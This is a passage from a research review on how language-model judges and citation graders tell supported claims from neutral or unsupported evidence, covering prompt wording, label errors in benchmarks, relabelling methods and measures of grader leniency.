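Atanasova and colleagues then added such deletions to the training data. They also took the sentence in each source document that shared the most words with the claim. They labeled it insufficient evidence when it appeared alone, and kept the original label when it was added to the real evidence, so a model can't get both right by counting matching words. When the three models voted together, F1 on the deletion test rose from 61 to 69 on FEVER, from 66 to 79 on HoVer and from 67 to 79 on VitaminC, and scores on the ordinary tests didn't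 fall. To avoid paying annotators, the researchers kept a deletion only if two other models called the result insufficient. This keeps the labels fairly accurate, but it also filters out deletions that models tend to overlook, perhaps including many of the adverbs.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) remove the sentences an LLM judge cites for its verdict and ask it again. They find that judges often keep the verdict. Their training method shows the model each claim twice, once with the full text and the correct label, and once with the annotated evidence removed and the label "not enough information".

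The second label, insufficient evidence, is wrong if the remaining text still supports the claim. When Thorne and colleagues asked expert annotators to search all of Wikipedia, one of them added 34 sentences of evidence for the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, mostly from lists of his films. Deleting one sentence from such a list leaves the claim well supported, and training on the result would teach a grader to reject good citations. Deng and colleagues therefore first have three language models look for other supporting sentences, and remove every sentence that at least two of them pick.

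## How language-model judges draw the line

LLM judges usually get their definition of support from a prompt, so a small change in wording can determine whether they count neutral evidence as support. The verdict also depends on the labels available to the judge, and possibly on what the model learned about the claim in training.

### What the prompt counts as support

Some prompts don't let the model label evidence as neutral. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to use both the supplied information and its own knowledge, and to answer only "support" or "refute". A model that remembers Harrison's date of birth should answer "support" whatever passage it sees. The prompt is reasonable for studying how models combine memory with evidence, but a developer who used it to check citations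 would get a very lenient grader.

Leung and colleagues wrote a stricter prompt for their benchmark of citation judges, but it gives mixed instructions. The judge first checks whether the claim's facts are present in the source, then answers "Do they match or are they consistent?", and then checks for contradictions. The guitarist passage fails the first test but passes the other two. Only the scoring rule at the end resolves the conflict, by giving 0 to facts that are "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable". A judge that follows this rule applies the support cut, while one that gives more weight to the word "consistent" moves towards the consistency cut. Leung and colleagues didn't test the prompt without that word, so the size of its effect is unknown.

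Their judges also scored each source for relevance, where the overlap with support did cause problems. Under the relevance prompt, a judge must decide both whether the source is on the claim's topic and whether it provides "supporting information". In one example, the claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum, but the cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite one, so the source is on topic but doesn't support the claim. Sources like this were the most common cause of disagreement about relevance. All eight judges rated a smaller share of sources relevant (42.9% to 72.0%) than the 79.3% in the gold labels, perhaps partly because some judges also required support.

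DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, merged relevance and sufficiency in a different way. They gave models summaries of published fact-checks and told them to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were "not relevant to the statement". This instruction doesn't cover a summary that is on topic but doesn't settle the claim. The label's definition does, but the judge has to detect the difference between the instruction and the definition.

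*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how well language models back up medical answers with quotations, has the most careful prompt of this group. The judge may use only the quotation as evidence. "Not supported" explicitly includes quotations that are "only topically related" to the claim, and a judge that can't decide between two verdicts must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. Like the other prompts, this one lacks a worked example of a passage that is on topic but doesn't support the claim.

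### Eight judges on one adversarial report

Leung and colleagues built their benchmark from a single long report covering 25 topics. They altered about 60% of its claims using 19 kinds of edits, such as changing a date or reversing cause and effect. The report contains 624 pairs of claims and citations. Six LLM judges proposed the gold labels, and a human reviewer checked them all. Only 115 pairs (18.4%) received a passing label for factual support.

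Leung and colleagues then tested eight judges on these pairs. Two of their published scores, F1 and Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance), depend only on how many supported and unsupported pairs a judge accepts. Together they are enough to work out both numbers:

| Judge | Supported pairs rejected (of 115) | Unsupported pairs accepted (of 509) | All pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 | 71 | 165 |
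| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 53 | 145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22 | 49 | 142 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38 | 25 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 15 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 13 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 | 12 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 10 | 73 |

The first three judges accepted more citations than were supported under the gold labels, and the other five accepted fewer. The share of supported citations that a judge wrongly rejected ranged from 0.183 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.470 for GPT-OSS-120B.

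Measured by rate, the main error in judging support is rejecting good citations, as Leung and colleagues conclude. Averaged over the eight judges, the false rejection rate was 31% and the false acceptance rate 6%. But the counts are much closer, at 289 wrong rejections and 248 wrong acceptances, because unsupported pairs were over four times as common as supported ones. For each of the three most accepting judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by more than two to one. Of the 165 citations GPT-5.4-mini accepted, 43% did not support the claim.

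Even the label "lenient" depends on what share of the claims are supported. If GPT-5.4-mini had the same two error rates on 100 claims, 60 of them supported, it would accept about 49 of the 60 and 6 of the other 40. That is 55 acceptances, compared with 60 in the gold labels, so the judge that looked most lenient on the benchmark would look slightly strict.

The benchmark also tests judges more on false claims than on neutral evidence. Most of the edits change a name, a number or the meaning of a claim, which usually makes it conflict with its source. A few, such as adding an invented detail or citing a page on another topic, are more likely to leave the source neutral. The judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest edits and nearly all the negated ones, so they are good at noticing that a claim has been altered.

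Those detection rates cover only edited claims. If the edits were spread evenly over the pairs, about 60% of pairs had an edited claim, but 82% were unsupported, so roughly one pair in five was unsupported as originally written. These pairs probably include sensible claims whose sources are on topic but lack a detail, which is the most common kind of neutral evidence in citation grading. A separate detection rate for these pairs would be more useful than the one for negations.

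### The middle label

A judge that can answer "partial support" may give that label to much of the neutral evidence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from 45 systems that search for passages and cite them. The study was part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. GPT-4o and the assessors each labelled the first citation of every sentence as full, partial or no support. GPT-4o's prompt used the "according to" test from AIS.

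On 6,742 pairs where the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the two agreed 56% of the time. The published totals and percentages give the whole pattern:

| Assessor's label | Pairs | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 | 75% | 22% | 4% |
| Partial support | 1,652 | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| No support | 2,338 | 17% | 44% | 39% |

GPT-4o accepted 17% of the pairs that assessors marked as no support if only full support counts as a pass, and about 60% if partial support also counts. TREC's scoring gives partial support half a point, and on that scale GPT-4o's labels average 0.64 and the assessors' average 0.53.

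Assessors' mistakes explain some of this gap. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-examine 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and an assessor disagreed. In the pairs labelled without GPT-4o's help, that person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Assessors had often overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage. In one pair, about Taylor Swift growing less naive as she matured, the assessor chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". The passage quotes someone saying she is now "way less naive", so GPT-4o seems to be right.

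GPT-4o also made lenient mistakes. It sometimes chose "partial support" when a passage shared only the sentence's theme and supported none of it, and "full support" after missing a detail at the end of the sentence. The written definitions may not have helped people. Thakur and colleagues define "no support" as a passage that is "completely irrelevant" and supports no part of the sentence, which leaves no obvious label for an on-topic passage that supports nothing, but GPT-4o's prompt doesn't mention irrelevance.

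TREC continued to check support in 2025. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) also describes a separate relevance scale, which has a level for passages that seem related to the query but answer no part of it. If a support scale had a similar level, judges could use it for the sitar passage instead of "partial".

The clinical study by Zhang and colleagues shows that results can depend heavily on how partial support is counted, even when the judge is strict. Fourteen language models answered 222 questions about heart disease, blood pressure and diabetes, using sections from four medical guidelines and copying out a quotation for each claim. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decided whether the quotations supported the claims fully, partially or not at all, or contradicted them. The share of a model's quoted claims that passed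 ranged from 33.8% to 79.0% when only full support counted, and from 83.1% to 100% when partial support also counted.

For Claude Opus 5, the two figures were 37.8% and 99.7%. One of its partially supported claims is that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covers the aspirin, the dose and the reason, but not the 12 weeks. The figures differ because they count the same verdicts in two ways, so the gap doesn't mean the judge was lenient. But a developer who asks this judge for a three-way or four-way verdict and passes everything except outright failures will approve nearly every citation, including the one for the aspirin claim.

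Zhang and colleagues also had two other models judge the same 7,049 claims. Adding up the published counts gives these shares:

| Judge | Full support | Partial support | None or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 46% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 48% | 9% |

Grok 4.3 judged claims to have no support about five times as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. In the answers of one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok rated 53.6% of claims as fully supported, while DeepSeek rated 73.5% that way. A detailed prompt therefore doesn't completely determine the standard a judge applies, and a developer who changes the judge has to measure the new one's errors.

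Two of the study's authors judged 70 claims without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts. One disagreed with six of the verdicts and the other with eight, and in every case DeepSeek had given the claim less credit. This may be because DeepSeek was instructed to choose the lower verdict when in doubt, but it was not tested without that instruction. The sample included only 30 claims that DeepSeek had marked as fully supported, so finding no mistakes among them is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%.

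### Judges that can say "not enough information"

Giving a judge a "not enough information" label helps only if the judge uses it. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models could assign each claim one of six degrees of truth or answer "not enough information". In the main condition, a search supplied summaries of three, six or nine fact-checks, each with PolitiFact's verdict. The researchers counted the information as sufficient if it included the summary of the fact-check about that claim, and insufficient otherwise.

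The models gave a verdict on truth for about 90% of claims, and both precision and recall for "not enough information" were low. The low recall is better evidence of a problem than the low precision, because it means that models often gave a verdict when the right summary was missing. The search found the right summary for about 97% of claims, so only about 3% called for the label. If a model used the label for 10% of claims, its precision could be at most about 30%, even if it caught every case.

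However, a model might still settle a claim when the summary is missing, either from another fact-check of a similar claim or from outside knowledge, which the prompt didn't forbid. Many of the verdicts were also presumably "false", so they don't measure how often a citation grader would wrongly accept a source. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are also well behind current ones. They used "not enough information" nearly twice as often for claims that PolitiFact rates "Pants on Fire", its label for ridiculous falsehoods. The search failed more often for those claims, so this is one sign that the models responded to missing evidence.

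*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of undecided claims. Its benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, contains 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Of the 1,738 claims used for testing, 929 are labelled "supported", 250 "refuted" and 559 "not enough information". Annotators had web pages to look at for almost all the undecided claims, so the last label seldom means that a search found nothing.

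Niwa and colleagues publish only combined scores, not errors for each label, but a minimum error rate can be calculated from one of their results. They showed the judge either the claim and its evidence alone, or those plus the question and the full answer the claim came from. From the claim and evidence alone, LLM-jp-4, an open Japanese model, labelled 54% of claims "Supported", almost exactly the correct share. With the question and answer added, it labelled 93% "Supported". Even if it accepted every claim that was actually supported, it must have wrongly accepted at least 84% of the rest, including at least three-quarters of the undecided ones.

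The prompt told the model to use the answer only to work out the topic and what pronouns refer to, and not to treat agreement with it as evidence. All four open models in the study lost accuracy when shown the surrounding answer, apparently because they took it as a reason to believe the claim. The accuracy of the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, changed much less. Developers can leave out the rest of the answer if they first rewrite each claim to make sense alone, as AIS requires.

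Under one of the benchmark's own conventions, annotators label a claim "Supported" if it denies that something happened, such as an announcement by the weather agency, and no page mentions the event. Most people would reason that way after a thorough search. But no page entails the claim, so a judge that required a supporting passage would be marked wrong.

### What the judge already believes

When a judge accepts a true claim paired with a neutral source, it may be relying on its memory. Models can judge many claims without evidence. On JSFactCheckBench, where random guessing gives a macro-F1 of 0.31, Niwa and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.60 from memory alone and about 0.75 when given the passage that settles the claim.

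Most experiments test a different situation, in which the judge's memory conflicts with the evidence. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 LLM judges to mark answers against a reference answer, and sometimes replaced the reference with a wrong one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge should accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Buffon", because its task is to compare the answer with the reference.

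Many judges failed to grade against the reference answer they were given. On science questions, replacing the reference with a random answer of the same type cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge already believed, which is good evidence that the judges were relying on memory. Worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and more detailed instructions did not solve it. Newer reasoning models did much better, and GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points.

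Judges in this experiment seem to have rejected too many answers, so the results don't show that memory makes judges lenient. The accuracy figure averages answers that match the false reference and answers that match the true one. A judge that relied entirely on memory would get both kinds wrong and score 0%, while a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o scored close to 50%, and Lee and colleagues report that judges lost most accuracy on answers that matched the false reference. In the Harrison example, that would mean rejecting the claim that he was 27 even though the false 1970 passage supports it. The experiment doesn't test for the different mistake of accepting that he was 25 on the strength of the guitarist passage, because none of its references leave the question unanswered.

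People may make that second mistake too. In the TREC study, one sentence said that Taylor Swift started dating Harry Styles soon after her breakup with Conor Kennedy. The cited passage mentioned Kennedy but not Styles. The human assessor marked the passage as full support, but GPT-4o correctly marked it as no support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on their memory of a topic.

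The clinical study offers some indirect evidence that a judge with a strict prompt can avoid using facts from its training to fill gaps in a quotation. Zhang and colleagues took the claims that DeepSeek had marked down because the quotation did not address a point, and searched the guideline sections for the missing support. They found it for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 such claims. DeepSeek had therefore withheld full marks from hundreds of claims that the guidelines support. It may well have learned some of those facts in training, but how many is unclear.

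Tests built from false claims can't show whether a judge relied on the source or on its training. In the benchmark by Leung and colleagues, a judge can use calculus from its training to reject the claim about a finite Taylor series without reading the textbook page. Its training and the source both support rejecting that claim, as they do for most of the edited claims. They support different verdicts when a claim is true but the source doesn't establish it.

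A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether a judge's memory makes neutral evidence look like support. Researchers could ask the judge factual questions without evidence, then turn the correct answer to each question into a claim, whether or not the judge got it right. They could pair each claim with an on-topic passage that neither supports nor contradicts it, and have people confirm this. If the judge accepted claims more often when it had answered the question correctly, at the same level of difficulty, memory would be the cause. Repeating the test with a prompt that forbids outside knowledge would show how much of the effect that instruction can remove.

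## Wrong and disputed labels in the test sets

When a grader accepts a claim that annotators labelled unsupported, the annotators may be wrong, as some of the TREC assessors were. A measured false acceptance rate therefore includes the annotators' mistakes as well as the grader's.

Even fairly rare label errors can inflate the rate a lot. Suppose 15 of every 100 claims labelled "unsupported" are in fact supported, and a grader accepts 90% of supported claims and 5% of unsupported ones. It will accept about 13.5 of the 15 mislabelled claims and 4.25 of the other 85, so its false acceptance rate looks like 18% when it is really 5%. Write $w$ for the share of "unsupported" labels that are wrong, $\tau$ for the true positive rate and $\alpha$ for the real false acceptance rate:

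$$\text{apparent rate} = (1-w)\,\alpha + w\,\tau.$$

With these labels, even a perfect grader would appear to accept 15% of unsupported claims. The same formula can also estimate a grader's real rate from its apparent one. The invented grader in the first section accepted 90% of supported claims and appeared to accept 40% of unsupported ones. If 15% of the "unsupported" labels were wrong, its real acceptance rate for unsupported claims would be $(0.40-0.135)/0.85$, or 31%. Label errors on this scale could explain most of an apparent rate of 18%, but less than a quarter of an apparent rate of 40%. They would explain even less if the grader accepted a smaller share of the mislabelled claims than of other supported claims, which is likely because claims that confuse annotators tend to be hard.

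The value of $w$ also depends on the share of claims that are supported. If annotators wrongly reject 5% of supported claims in a test set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, about 5% of the "unsupported" labels will be wrong. If 90% of the claims are supported, the same annotators produce 4.5 wrong "unsupported" labels for every 10 right ones, and $w$ rises to 31%.

### A recheck of 14 datasets

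Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong labels in 1,749 examples from 14 public datasets, about half labelled "attributable" and half "not attributable". Four language models judged every example, and at least one disagreed with the label in 40% of cases. Three LLM judges then assessed the dissenting model's reasoning, and the researchers kept the 344 examples where all three approved of it. Five of the researchers checked these by hand, with two people checking each example.

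| Finding | Examples | Share of the 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

They sorted the ambiguous examples into four main kinds:

- *Contextual* (38%): the document is incomplete or indirect. It might give only part of a person's name when the claim gives the full name.
- *Linguistic* (30%): a word or sentence has more than one reasonable reading.
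- *Knowledge* (20%): the inference needs a fact that the document leaves out. In one football story, a model accepted a claim because it treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same club, which an annotator might not know.
- *Numerical* (10%): the verdict depends on rounding, such as whether 1,000.3 supports 1,000.

Many of these disputes are about how much inference to allow, which the AIS definition doesn't specify. A grader that accepts the football claim has applied a looser standard than the annotator, and calling that a mistake assumes the annotator's standard is right.

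At least 69 of the 117 wrong labels had rejected a supported claim, the kind of error that makes a grader look lenient. By the published totals, the attributable set grew from 872 examples to 897, while the other set shrank from 869 to 693. The starting totals are slightly off, since the counts for the separate datasets add up to 876 and 873, which do make 1,749. The attributable set therefore grew by 21, from 876 to 897. If all the ambiguous examples were removed from the "not attributable" set, then 69 corrected examples must have moved into the attributable set and 48 must have moved out. If any ambiguous examples were removed from the attributable set, more than 69 must have moved in.

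Most of the 159 ambiguous examples were also originally labelled "not attributable". OpenAI's o1 accepted about 136 of them, but its macro-F1 against the original labels was only 9.4%, which is possible only if annotators had labelled fewer than 40 of the examples attributable. By these counts, about a quarter of the "not attributable" labels were wrong or disputed, compared with at most 8% of the attributable ones. Between 8% and 10% of the "not attributable" labels were plainly wrong, so a perfect grader would have appeared to accept at least that share of unsupported claims.

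Seo and colleagues called the corrected examples ClearFacts and the ambiguous ones GrayFacts. The choice of examples changed the ranking of graders, here by macro-F1:

| Grader | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
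| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck accepted 56% of the ambiguous examples and o1 about 86%, so the original labels, which were mostly "not attributable", favoured MiniCheck. But when Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to o1's prompt, it accepted only about 60% of the ambiguous examples.

### Errors that nobody looked for

Seo and colleagues inspected an example only if a model disagreed with its label. If the annotators and all four models accepted the same unsupported claim, nobody looked at it again, which can make the results misleading.

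Suppose a test set contains 100 supported claims and 100 unsupported ones. The annotators wrongly reject 5 of the supported claims, and they wrongly accept 20 of the unsupported ones because the evidence is close to the claim. A grader accepts all 100 supported claims and the same 20 unsupported ones. Measured against the labels, it accepts 5 of the 85 claims labeled unsupported, a false acceptance rate of 6%. The researchers inspect those 5 disagreements, find that the grader was right every time and correct the labels. The measured rate falls to 0%, although the grader still accepts 20% of the claims that are actually unsupported.

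This is also the reverse of the calculation at the start of the section, which showed that strict labels make a grader look more lenient than it is. Lenient labels can make a grader look stricter than it is if the annotators and the grader wrongly accept the same evidence, as may well happen when a passage shares most of the claim's words. If the annotators had wrongly accepted 20 unsupported claims at random, the grader's rate on the other 80 would still be about right.

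Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. In discrepancy analysis, they retest only the patients on whom the two tests disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says this method is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates.

Whether researchers find labels that are too lenient or too strict depends on which labels they check. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) checked only labels that might be too lenient. They took 101 news summaries that GPT-4 classified as inconsistent with the article but that AggreFact, a benchmark for summaries, labelled consistent. In 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation identified a real error, so at least 6% of the benchmark's labels were too lenient. Seo and colleagues also drew on AggreFact, and in their examples from its CNN portion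 the attributable set grew by about 14 and the other set fell from 47 to 21. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and each study was better placed to find one of them. Models that readily classify claims as supported, as o1 did with the ambiguous examples, will mostly reveal labels that are too strict.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used a better checking procedure, but it could miss the same kind of error. They sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets in *TRUE* and combined four language models' verdicts on each example. Where the combined verdict differed from the label, two of the paper's authors judged the example again without seeing the verdict or the label.

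| Dataset | Kind of text | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| VitaminC | Fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

These percentages come to 84 wrong labels in 182 disagreements, so the original annotators were right in slightly more of these cases than the models. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Some rise was almost guaranteed, because the experts changed a label only when the combined models disagreed with it. Every change therefore improved the combined score, and GPT-4 was one of the four models.

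DeBERTa, which Nahum and colleagues had trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from second place to eighth out of nine when the labels were corrected. It may have learned the annotators' habits along with the task, in which case it had scored higher under the old labels partly by repeating the annotators' mistakes.

### Different evidence, different tasks

Annotators and graders sometimes disagree because they saw different text, and each can be right about what they were shown. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined seven datasets of claims and citations and examined 321 errors by GPT-3.5. They attributed 66% of the errors to the model overlooking or misreading details, and another 26.8% to the annotators and the model having different information. Annotators had often seen the whole web page, and sometimes the earlier claims in the answer, while the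 model saw only an extract. The 26.8% is a share of the model's errors, and Li and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean a quarter of the labels are wrong. Only 11.2% of the errors involved what they call a label issue.

One claim is that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. The extract is from a page about that season and includes the words "Pickler and her partner Derek Hough won the competition". The annotator chose "not attributable", and Li and colleagues say this is because "Pickler" is ambiguous. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim, as most readers probably would, which counts as a false acceptance on the benchmark.

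Li and colleagues give an example of a label issue which shows that people who recheck labels also make mistakes. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the extract, by 2026 Ireland will not have been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". They say the extract can't justify the label "attributable". But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the annotator's label looks right, as long as the reader can tell which finals the writer means.

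Labels can also make a judge look too strict. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted a false claim in a set of source passages, had language models answer questions from the altered passages, and asked LLM judges to compare the answers with the original passages. The label recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted claim, but the judges checked for any factual error. One answer didn't repeat the planted claim but wrongly attributed another body's accounting rule to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The judge flagged the answer, which counted as a false alarm. A reviewer examined 25 apparent false alarms and found that 22 were real errors of this sort, 2 came from wrong labels and 1 was unclear, so none was clearly the judge's mistake.

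### Where people disagree most

Annotators often disagree about whether evidence is sufficient. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, turned yes-or-no questions from a search engine into 10,987 claims, and had crowd workers check them against sections of Wikipedia articles. (The dataset is now called AmbiFC.) All the workers agreed on 63,201 sections. The disagreements were as follows:

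| Labels in dispute | Sections |
|---|---|
| Supported or neutral | 20,366 |
| Refuted or neutral | 10,778 |
| Supported or refuted | 6,248 |

Workers disagreed between supported and neutral over three times as often as between supported and refuted, partly because most sections were neutral, which gave them more chances to disagree about that label. Still, a citation grader has to tell supported from neutral, and overall agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.361. Thorne and colleagues used a statistical model to settle each dispute and dropped the least certain 5% of annotations, so a grader's score doesn't show which labels the workers disagreed on.

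The annotation guidelines for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, explain why one annotator may reach a verdict when a second chooses "not enough evidence". The first may have forgotten to record some evidence, relied on a detail in the original fact-checking article, or overestimated the strength of the evidence. A third person then looks for more evidence to settle the disagreement. This is sensible in fact-checking, where the aim is to reach a verdict on the claim, but it doesn't work for testing citation graders because adding evidence changes the citation they are supposed to judge.

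Agreement can be much better when annotators have a narrow question and time to answer it. Two people checked near-misses for Qiu and colleagues without seeing the existing labels or model predictions, and they agreed on 94.8% of the decisions about whether the evidence was insufficient (a Cohen's kappa of 0.743). The evidence turned out to be sufficient in 10.8% of the candidates: 5.6% supported the claim and the other 5.2% refuted it. Only the supporting examples can inflate a yes-or-no grader's apparent false acceptance rate. By the formula above, a grader with a real false acceptance rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 90% would appear to wrongly accept about 10% of all the candidates.

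The annotators read every candidate, so the 5.6% estimate doesn't depend on which ones a model disputed. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2.8% to 8.8%.

### Relabelling fairly

A fair recheck has to include examples where the grader and the label agree. Researchers can sort the test set into four groups by label and verdict, check a random sample from each, and scale the number of errors in each sample up to the size of its group. In the invented test set, the grader and the annotators both accepted 115 claims. A random sample of 23 would contain about 4 unsupported claims, which scales up to the 20 that reviewers would miss by checking only disagreements.

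Selvam and Ghosh had a reviewer check 31 cases where the label and the judge both found no error, and the reviewer found none either. Up to about 10% of such cases could still contain an error. Finding none in 300 cases would lower that limit to 1%.

People who relabel the test set shouldn't see the old label, the grader's verdict or its reasoning. Seo and colleagues' annotators read the model's reasoning and decided whether it was correct, which makes it easy to go along with a plausible argument. Relabellers also need the same extract and the same written definition of support as the grader. If they can open the full web page, they are judging different evidence from the grader.

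A developer who estimates $w$ from such a sample can correct the false acceptance rate for the whole test set. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* lists similar corrections for medical tests, including one that gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure. Without an estimate, reporting how often the grader agrees with the labels is safer than calling every difference an error. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends the terms "positive and negative agreement" for medical tests when the reference standard is imperfect.

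Disputed examples should stay in the test set with their own label. Dropping them, as ClearFacts does, gives cleaner scores but removes many of the cases closest to the line between partial and full support. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of the 693 clearly unsupported examples in ClearFacts and, like o1, accepts 136 of the 159 disputed examples in GrayFacts. Its false acceptance rate is 5% without the disputed examples and 20% if they all count as unsupported. If both figures were published, a developer could see how much of the grader's apparent leniency depends on the standard of support.

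## Whether graders are lenient, and how to correct for it

With better labels, researchers could measure how often one grader is wrong. To find out whether graders in general lean towards acceptance, they need to give several graders the same claims and evidence. Goo and colleagues did this with 208 claims from SciFact. The cited abstracts support 137 of the claims and refute the other 71.

| Grader | True positive rate | True negative rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
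|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 1.36 | −0.59 |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.23 | 1.30 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the two rates. They come from signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge tells two classes apart from how readily it picks one of them:

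$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(1-\text{TNR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{TPR}) + z(1-\text{TNR})\right],$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A grader that guesses has a $d'$ of 0. A negative $c$ means that it leans towards accepting, and a positive $c$ that it leans towards rejecting.

The five graders have almost the same $d'$, so they are about equally good at telling supported claims from refuted ones. They differ in how strong the evidence must be before they call a claim supported. Goo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using the area under the ROC curve, which was between 0.87 and 0.90 for the three graders that return a continuous score.

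A grader's threshold for counting evidence as support also shifts easily with the prompt. On a separate set of 802 claims, AttrScore-3B had a true positive rate of 0.94 and a true negative rate of 0.48 with one prompt, and 0.87 and 0.72 with another. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, a prompt that focused the model on the cited page raised recall but also raised the false positive rate by 1.0 to 24.7 points. The way evidence is presented matters in other tasks too. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other models' decisions, one model wrongly rejected 96% of good decisions in one condition. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described cut this to 65%.

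The unsupported claims in the SciFact comparison are all refuted, so AttrScore-3B's true negative rate of 0.54 doesn't measure how the grader handles neutral evidence.

Goo and colleagues also ran graders on real answers from AI research assistants, where nobody had labelled the citations. Based on their agreement figures, AttrScore-3B flagged about 13 of 300 citations as unsupported, GPT-4o about 20 and DeBERTa-NLI about 53. The graders also disagreed about which citations were bad. If they had differed only in strictness, the two stricter graders would have flagged everything that AttrScore-3B did, but DeBERTa-NLI flagged 9 of those 13 citations and GPT-4o only 5.

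### Errors in both directions

The best evidence that graders lean towards acceptance comes from Godbole and Jia, who tested five graders on 14 datasets of claims and sources. They report that true negative rates were more than 10 points below true positive rates on 9 of the 14 datasets. Their published error rates show how much this depends on the grader. The last two columns give the number of datasets where one error rate exceeded the other by more than 10 points.

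| Grader | Average false acceptance rate | Average false rejection rate | Mainly accepts wrongly | Mainly rejects wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 34% | 12% | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35% | 21% | 7 | 1 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 31% | 16% | 7 | 2 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 31% | 24% | 6 | 4 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 24% | 29% | 3 | 5 |

Four of the five graders accepted unsupported claims more often than they rejected supported ones. However, the datasets put neutral and contradicted claims in one class, and Godbole and Jia assume that the human labels are accurate. All five are also well behind current models.

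The same grader can be lenient towards copied text and strict towards paraphrase. Godbole and Jia found this pattern across graders when they sorted claims by the share of their two-word sequences that also appear in the source. In summaries and long answers, the graders caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source. They also rejected supported claims more often when those claims shared little wording with it.

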